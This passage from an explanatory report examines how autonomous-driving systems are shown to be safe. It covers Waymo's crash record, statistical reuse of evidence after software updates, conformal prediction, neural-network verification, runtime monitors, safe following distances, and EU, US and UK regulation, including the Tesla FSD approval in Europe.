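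An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a different period and only the more serious crashes.

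The record has gaps that more miles of the same kind would not fill. It covers only surface streets, so it leaves out the freeways where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. None of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even zero deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate.

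### Do old miles count for new software?

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results. In an earlier update, it reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one version would need more than a year to cover 275 million miles. Waymo replaced the August 2025 version, which had the school-bus fault, after 11 weeks.

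Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much the old miles are worth. They start with an assessor who is already 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the possibility that the car is just worse than human drivers. The odds of a safe car are then 9 to 1, and the assessor wants 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. With $p$ as the human death rate, $n$ clean miles multiply the odds by about $e^{pn}$, so

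$$9\,e^{pn} = 19, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p} \approx 69 \text{ million miles}$$

The assessor needs only a quarter of the 275 million miles because most of the required confidence comes from the initial 90%. If the initial confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

Now suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and the developer updates its software. The further miles it needs without a death depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one:

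| Confidence in the update | Further miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about whether the update broke something requires 19 million miles of driving, because the old version's miles can't rule that out, however well it drove. If the assessor is 80% confident in the update, the new version needs more miles than the original did, because the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the original but has only a comparison to support the update.

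An engineer might reach 99% confidence in a small change to hand-written code by reading it, but nobody can read a retrained network this way. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that developers probably can't use data from earlier versions of learned software to support a reliability claim, because the models lack explainability. Testing the old and new versions on the same scenes could provide some of the missing confidence. But in *ContinualDrive*, a single update changed the result in over a quarter of the scenes outside the group it trained on.

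A change of conditions also reduces the value of old evidence, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors usually either reuse all the old evidence or throw it all away. In its example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer, with an assumed 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

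### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to a single prediction. Suppose a driving system predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. Engineers take 99 recorded pedestrians who were not in the training data, measure how far off each prediction was, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th is 0.8 metres, they draw a circle of that radius around the next prediction. The guarantee is

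$$P(\text{pedestrian is inside the circle}) \ge 0.9$$

If the new pedestrian is a random draw from the same population as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For $n$ examples and an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the general rule in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) is to use the error in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

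Engineers can use this method without understanding the network. It works however bad the predictions are, because worse predictions produce bigger circles. But guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes a lot of data. To promise that at most one circle in a million will miss, engineers need at least 999,999 examples.

The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that if the new case comes from a different distribution, the circles may miss more often than the guarantee allows. Weather can violate the assumption. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that it lasts for minutes at a time and may be rare in the calibration data, so the conditions a car meets are not a random sample.

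The promise can also hold on average while failing in fog. Suppose 5% of the calibration scenes are foggy, and the circles contain the pedestrian 92% of the time in clear weather but only 52% of the time in fog. The average is

$$0.95 \times 0.92 + 0.05 \times 0.52 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds, but on a foggy morning almost half the circles miss. *CLEAR* (2025) gives a similar example in which coverage is 90% overall but 70% or less for extreme inputs.

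Sometimes the error is in the safe direction. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set its margins using slow traffic and tested them on fast traffic, which is more predictable. The margins contained 99.8% of the outcomes instead of the intended 90%. Engineers can't tell whether a new condition will raise or lower that percentage until they have data from it.

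### Proving something about a network

*Formal verification* covers every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. The usual method for neural networks is *bound propagation*, which passes a range of inputs through the layers and calculates a range that must contain the output.

For example, a tiny network might have one input, a brightness $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes $h_1 = \max(0,\, 2x - 0.5)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, then outputs a braking deceleration of $2h_1 + 3h_2$ metres per second squared. Over this range, $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and $h_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, so the deceleration must lie between 1.8 and 3.2.

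Suppose the network must brake at 2 m/s² or more. It does, since its true range is 2.4 to 2.6, but these bounds are too wide to prove it. They allow $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be at their lowest together, which no single brightness can produce. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and recalculating gives minimums of 2.1 and 2.2 for the two parts, which completes the proof. Larger networks can need enormous numbers of splits.

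*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what current verification tools can handle. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and the task was to prove that small changes to one or more pixels would not change its answer. Transformers, the type of network inside VLAs, are harder to verify. The two image classifiers in the competition's transformer benchmark had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because the researchers who supplied them deliberately kept them small. Other benchmarks included larger networks with transformer parts, but only four or five input numbers could vary. By comparison, Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, according to Yu and colleagues.

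The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Researchers chose many of the problems to suit the tools, so this rate may not hold for useful properties in general. Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, so trusting a claimed proof means trusting the software that produced it. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that others can check. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to write the second-placed tool in two months, so the size limits may change quickly.

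### From clear air to fog

Most verification work considers tiny changes to pixels, which have little to do with weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to prove something more useful. They trained four small networks to steer a car in the CARLA simulator and rendered each camera position twice, for example in clear air and in fog. They then defined every strength of fog as a blend of the two images:

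$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The verifier handles one unknown, $s$, instead of thousands of separate pixels. It calculates how far the steering can drift at any strength of fog. On one road, a single calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes.

To decide how much drift is dangerous, they used the car's geometry. At speed $v$, with a distance $L$ between the axles, a constant steering error $\delta$ (in radians) lasting $T$ seconds moves the car sideways by about

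$$\frac{v^2 T^2 \delta}{2L}$$

The car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side and was travelling at 8.9 metres per second. The resulting limit was 0.84 degrees, which corresponds to an error lasting about 1.9 seconds.

The calculation required no further driving and identified conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather would leave its lane. It also showed that testing only the two ends of the range is not enough, because one network steered worst at an intermediate strength.

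The proof covers blended images, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so half as much fog doesn't look like an average of a clear image and a foggy one. Ghalan and colleagues tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. They had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random. They fitted $T$ to the results of simulated driving, so the link between the proven steering limit and staying in the lane is partly empirical.

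### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

For the kerb scene, engineers would like to prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is in its path. They can write this condition directly for a modular planner, because its input is a list of objects with positions. An end-to-end model takes pixels as input, and nobody knows how to write "a pedestrian is present" as a condition on pixels.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) shows that defining a person as a head, a torso, arms and legs fails because someone then has to define a leg in pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and nobody can describe which ones do.

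Researchers have proposed replacing the missing definition with a program. *CAMUS* includes a simulator in the proof, so the claim becomes that the model avoids every pedestrian the simulator can draw. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a network that generates images from a few settings. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network, $g$, to recognise an object such as a stop sign, and then tries to prove that the driving network $f$ responds to it:

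$$\text{for every image } x:\quad g(x) = \text{stop sign} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{slow down}$$

The proof doesn't cover a stop sign that $g$ misses. If a branch hides half the sign and both networks overlook it, the car drives through without contradicting the theorem. The paper therefore recommends training $g$ on different data from the other network. This makes shared mistakes less likely, but developers have to measure by how much, so the formal guarantee depends on a statistical one.

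### Monitors that watch the model

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public research on these systems offers better benchmark scores instead of formal guarantees. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need *runtime monitors*, which are separate checks that watch or limit the planner while the car drives.

One type of monitor detects unfamiliar input. Developers can train a small network called an autoencoder to compress and redraw ordinary camera images. It redraws a familiar street well and an unfamiliar one badly, so a large error can trigger an alarm. But the error measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how dangerous it is, so a mural on a wall might set off the alarm while an ordinary-looking red light in Manhattan would not.

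Other monitors check the planned path. Yu and colleagues compare it with the model's stated reasoning. They also cite monitors that compare the path with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a simpler system if the two conflict.

### A safe distance, and what it depends on

Monitors can also enforce fixed rules. The best known are *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Its rule for following another car asks how much room the car behind needs in the worst case. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, may even be accelerating at $a$ during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe gap is

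$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $b_{\min}$ is the braking that the rear car can count on, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking expected from the front car. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its stopping distance after that, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

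For two cars travelling at 10 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$, the minimum gap is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25, or about 14.1 metres. If the rear car keeps at least this gap and brakes as required, and neither car exceeds the assumed limits, the rear car cannot hit the car in front, whatever network planned the path.

But the monitor can only use the speeds and positions that the car's perception system supplies. Suppose the vehicle ahead has actually stopped:

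| Perception reports | Gap that the monitor enforces |
|---|---|
| A stopped vehicle | 20.4 m |
| A vehicle moving at 5 m/s | 18.8 m |
| A vehicle moving at 10 m/s | 14.1 m |
| No vehicle | None |

In the third case, the monitor would allow a gap six metres too short even though its arithmetic was correct. Uber's car in Tempe had this kind of problem, since its software treated Herzberg as stationary whenever it labelled her an unknown object. The safe gap also depends on the assumed limits. If a wet road reduces the rear car's guaranteed braking to 3 m/s², the safe gap for two moving cars rises from 14.1 to 19.2 metres, so the monitor needs data on whether the road is wet.

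A monitor therefore adds the most safety if it has its own source of information. In the crashes that NHTSA is investigating, Tesla's driving software and the software meant to detect glare and dust failed together, and both used the same cameras. A simple emergency brake that uses lidar or radar can also fail, but less often for the same reasons as the cameras. Such a system could also be simple enough to verify with conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this verification could help justify the 90% initial confidence in their calculation.

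### Assembling a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ghalan and colleagues summarise several technical standards that apply to its parts. ISO 26262, the established standard for car electronics, covers components whose possible failures engineers can list. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as low sun shining into a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that UL 4600 also encourages developers to use evidence from operation on the road.

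An outline for the kerb scene might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for pedestrians in its operating area | Closed-loop tests and the road record | The tests match the area, and old miles count for this version |
| The car slows down when its cameras are impaired | Tests of the detector in fog, dust and glare | The detector doesn't fail whenever the cameras do |
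| The planner responds to the pedestrian and not to a shortcut | Paired scenes and activation patching | The engineers thought of the right shortcuts |
| The car never follows a path that breaks the distance rule | A proof about the monitor | Perception supplies accurate positions and speeds |

ISO 21448 bears most directly on the second claim and ISO/PAS 8800 on the third, while UL 4600 covers the whole argument. The table's last column is the most useful. A pedestrian whom the cameras can't distinguish from a van could undermine all four kinds of evidence at once. Treating them as independent layers of protection and multiplying the layers' failure rates would then make the car look far safer than it is.

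The standards don't solve the problem of a model that can't be read. Ghalan and colleagues observe that the standards all depend on engineers being able to list what might go wrong, and that this is hardest to do for the best-performing end-to-end models.

### Is a good record enough?

If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, perhaps nobody needs to know why. People already share the road with human drivers, whose brains they can't inspect and who often explain their own mistakes wrongly. Waiting for explanations could also lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and its safety page cites a RAND study that found deploying such cars earlier, when they are only slightly safer than people, could prevent more harm than waiting for better ones. A company that chose a more explainable but less capable model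 could end up injuring more people. The explanations might also be false, as the tests of Alpamayo's stated reasons showed.

This is a strong argument for keeping Waymo's cars on the streets where they built that record, but a much weaker argument that the next version of the software will be safe. Suppose an update introduced a fault that caused one extra injury crash every million miles. Waymo's injury rate would more than double, from 0.67 to 1.67, yet it would still be 56% below the human rate. The new software would still compare very well with human drivers, even though it was injuring people the old software would not have injured.

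A system with a good record can also be closer to failing than the record shows. Motional's test car always stopped for the cyclist, but the concept display helped reveal that only the backup brakes were preventing a collision. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) argues more generally that explanations can contribute to safety analysis as well as to public trust, and this case is good evidence for that.

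Engineers can also fill the gap without understanding the network. Paired tests can reveal a regression, and an independent braking system can limit the harm it does. Waymo uses its safety case to judge whether a new release is safe, rather than treating its record as proof. After the release, it uses crash data to check whether that process is working. A newer company with an end-to-end model and only a few million miles of driving has no long record, so it has to rely almost entirely on tests, independent safety systems and whatever its engineers can learn about why the model acts as it does.

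## What do regulators ask for when they cannot inspect the model?

Regulators have to decide whether a new system may use public roads before it has a long driving record. In Europe they do this through *type approval*, in which a national authority checks one design and the maker can then sell copies of it. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 such approvals a year for vehicles and parts, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

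Regulators test how a self-driving car behaves and check how the company works, because nobody knows how to write a limit for the weights of an end-to-end model. With a headlamp or a brake hose, they can measure the part and compare the result with a limit.

### What the EU requires of driverless cars

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets approval rules for cars that drive without human supervision. It covers only vehicles in a set area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The maker defines the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds in which the system is meant to work. The car must recognise when rain, fog or darkness takes it outside those limits, and then stop safely.

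The EU also caps most driverless vehicle types at 1,500 new registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting the cap, starting with automated parking at up to 30 km/h.

Next come the scenario tests. If someone moves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision as long as the time to impact at that moment is at least

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

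where $v$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s²), $\rho$ is the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and $\tau$ is the time the brakes need to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 10 metres per second this comes to 1.08 seconds, or 10.8 metres. The rule applies whatever the weather, but only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The standard is lower for a pedestrian who steps out from behind something. The car only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact, so a car travelling at 36 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 16 km/h and still pass.

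The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder for a maker to train for a known test. Some tests check for unnecessary braking, such as braking hard for a manhole lid. Makers can use simulation for only part of the evidence. They have to convince the authority by other means that the car is safe in conditions that nobody tests. These conditions make up most of what the car will meet, because there are tens of thousands of combinations of weather, light and road.

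The authority also audits the company's *safety management system* (its procedures for setting requirements, testing, tracking failures and releasing software). The certificate lasts up to three years. Once the cars are on the road, the company must report serious crashes without delay and certain other problems within a month. It must also report every year whether the cars perform as the original assessment predicted.

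### Documents designed for readable software

Parts of the regulation are hard to apply to end-to-end models. The manufacturer has to list every input to the system and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour. Engineers can get this information from the code of a hand-written planner, but with an end-to-end model, even the manufacturer may not know it.

The authority also simulates faults in individual units of the system to see how the car reacts. This works well for a failed camera, but a network that confuses a pedestrian with the van behind them has no broken unit, because it is operating as trained. The regulation covers missed detections separately, along with fog and low sun, and relies on the scenario tests and the manufacturer's hazard analysis to address them.

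The maker can keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises but must let the authority inspect it. The regulation therefore deals fairly well with withheld information, at least for the authority, but it provides no method for examining an opaque network.

### Does approval settle whether the car is safe?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the regulation never resolves the uncertainty. Eriksson builds on three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the expertise to understand them, and machine learning doesn't follow steps that match human reasoning. Eriksson adds a fourth kind, which is behaviour that emerges only when a car interacts with an open, physical environment. Even a perfect explanation of the network would not remove this fourth kind, because it depends on what other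 people on the road do.

On this account, European regulators have responded by restricting where the cars drive, judging how the whole system behaves instead of how its parts work, and continuing to test after sale. Testing after sale removes the boundary between testing a car and deploying it. Eriksson concludes that the public have become subjects in a laboratory that keeps expanding, while companies and regulators adjust the technology and the rules as they go.

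The regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of driving as a possible safety target. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet meets this target would require about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take five and a half years. No authority could collect that evidence before approval, and software updates would keep reducing its value.

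The best defence of the regulation is that, if nobody can establish a low death rate without driving on public roads, the only choices are to ban the cars or to let them on gradually and watch closely. The cap limits how many people a bad system can endanger, and the reporting rules give the authority a chance to catch problems early. The regulation allows some risk, but it requires the car to be no more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle in comparable service.

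Society also licenses new human drivers after a short test, and they get much of their practice among people who never agreed to it. Unlike a new driver's bad habit, however, a fault in a driving model affects every car that runs the same version. Gradual release is therefore reasonable, provided that somebody independent examines the results and can stop the release.

### Tesla's approval in Europe

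Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known European case, falls outside that regulation because it needs a driver who watches the road. It counts as driver assistance, which comes under UN Regulation 171, but its functions don't fully fit those rules. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's main type-approval law, which allows an exemption for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the existing rules require. RDW points out that Ford had already used this route for hands-free motorway driving.

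RDW announced its approval on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. It was valid only in the Netherlands at first, though other countries could recognise it. By early June, Lithuania and Estonia had done so, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026).

EU-wide approval requires a vote by member states in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The committee discussed Tesla's application at two meetings without voting. The draft agenda for December 15 is the first to mention a possible vote (Faisal, 2026, *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). To pass, the proposal needs support from 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

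*Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) counted 12 supporters after Italy's endorsement in November. France said on December 4 that it would vote in favour, according to *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026). That would make 13 if the earlier count is right and didn't already include France.

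EU-wide approval of Tesla's system is still uncertain. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants safety-related changes first. Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removes the system's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal (2026), *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In an email quoted in Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*, a Finnish official questioned hands-free driving on icy roads with an 80 km/h limit.

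The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for safer roads, has made the most detailed objections. Its *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) raised concerns about letting drivers take their hands off the wheel and the car start manoeuvres by itself. ETSC later asked governments not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered its questions. One question was whether anyone had independently shown that the system improves safety and adds no new risks. ETSC said no public evidence supported either claim.

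ETSC also objects to the procedure. Its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* explains that if the committee approves the exemption, the Commission must start adapting the general rules to match. A closed meeting about one company's product could therefore decide what every carmaker may sell.

Tesla has responded with test mileage, a new name and a good deal of lobbying. Heise's *Tesla FSD in the EU* reports that the company said it had tested the system over more than a million kilometres in 17 European countries. According to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, Tesla also offered to rename the system, which it now sells in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name may stop some drivers from expecting too much of the car, but neither the name nor the mileage provides the independent comparison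 that ETSC asked for.

The lobbying may have hurt Tesla's case. Four days after the Dutch decision, before regulators had seen any documentation, a Tesla manager was pressing Swedish officials to approve the system, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). Another manager apologised to a Norwegian official for the emails Tesla owners had been sending to regulators.

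### What outsiders have been able to see

RDW's general manager summed up the agency's position in a spring interview as "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (quoted in ARY News, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). After questions in the Dutch parliament in June, the agency published a short explanation saying it had carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, and had used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe.

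Those figures measure the amount of testing, not its results. Covering 1.8 million kilometres in RDW's own 3,000 or so hours would have required an average speed of about 600 km/h, so most of the distance presumably came from Tesla. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected the data and had its own experts review the statistics.

The main comparison was between recent Teslas without the system and test vehicles with it. If trained test drivers supervised the test vehicles, their skill could account for some or all of any safety benefit. RDW's experts may have corrected for this, but outsiders can't check because the agency hasn't published the analysis. It says manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval, so it can't always give details.

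RDW also says that nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system drove about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. It doesn't define a relevant incident or state how much of that distance the system drove. Even if the system drove all of it, that is only about one eighteenth of the distance needed to show a death rate as low as that of American drivers. A human was also supervising, so the record is evidence about the driver and the system together.

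RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, which is a real safeguard. It is less clear who would investigate a problem in another country that adopts RDW's approval. According to ETSC, a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would analyse reports from those countries, and RDW replied that it would contact the country concerned and discuss the situation. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat such crashes more like aviation accidents and publish their findings. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticises Europe's lack of an equivalent to the American agency that investigated the Uber crash in Tempe.

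### The United States, the UN and Britain

In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before it goes on sale. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. No federal standard includes a general test of how a self-driving system handles traffic. Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA can demand documents and seek a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. States can also require permits, which is how California was able to bar Waymo from its freeways.

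NHTSA's approach can be slow. Its inquiry into how Tesla's cameras perform in poor visibility is still open three years after the fatal crash it covers. But the agency publishes its questions, complaint counts and recall reports, so outsiders can learn more in the United States than in Europe about how these systems fail. European authorities, though, can refuse a system before anyone is hurt.

A planned UN regulation would spread something like the European approach to many more countries. The regulation combines an audit of the maker's safety management with a safety case, tests and monitoring on the road. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a final vote planned for June. A new UN vehicle regulation takes effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one would not be in force by early December even if the vote passed on schedule.

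Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in May 2024, requires authorised cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than average human driving. The Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information from the government. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame, much as ETSC wants for the EU. The government planned to start small commercial pilots in spring 2026 and the full system in the second half of 2027.

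### What a data recorder has to store

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a driverless car to record events such as the system switching on or off, starting an emergency manoeuvre, having a failure or detecting a collision. Each entry must include the date, time, position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". Cars fitted with an ordinary crash recorder also store data such as speed and braking from about the last five seconds before impact. American rules require similar data if a car has a recorder, and a 2024 rule will extend the recorded period to 20 seconds.

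If the car in the kerb scene fails to brake for the pedestrian, it never starts an emergency manoeuvre, so the first relevant entry may be the collision. Each entry's time also only has to be accurate to within a second, and the car travels 10 metres in that time. The crash recorder would give investigators a more precise account of the last few seconds, but it would mainly cover the car's own movement.

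| What an investigator needs to know | What it takes to find out | Does the EU regulation require the car to store it? |
|---|---|---|
| Was the system driving, and which version? | Event log | Yes |
| How fast was the car going, and did it brake? | Crash recorder | Yes, if the car has one |
| What could the cameras see? | Sensor recordings | No |
| Would the model do the same again? | Sensor recordings, weights and any random starting values | Only the software version |
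| Why did it not brake? | All of these, plus edited scenes and tests inside the network | No |

Investigators can use the required data to reconstruct much of what the car did, but not why it did it. Developers often keep far more data than the rules require, including video, but investigators can use it only if the company shares it willingly or is legally compelled to.

### Does any rule require an explanation?

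The recorder's "reason" field is the closest these rules come to requiring an explanation of an individual decision. It applies only to the listed events, and the words "as appropriate" give the maker wide discretion. A short code such as "obstacle ahead" would probably be enough. In an end-to-end model, that code might come from a side output or a separate monitor, so it might not be the real reason for the decision.

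NHTSA asks for the cause of a defect on its recall form, but the answer covers a whole fleet, and Waymo left it blank in two of its recall reports. British inspectors will be able to demand information about an incident, but they can't get an explanation from a company that doesn't have one. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI, such as certain decisions about credit or jobs, but it leaves cars almost entirely to the type-approval rules.

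Under a European directive on compensation for defective products, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard for an injured person to prove, the court can presume the product was defective unless the company shows otherwise. A pedestrian could therefore win compensation even if nobody finds out why the car failed to brake.
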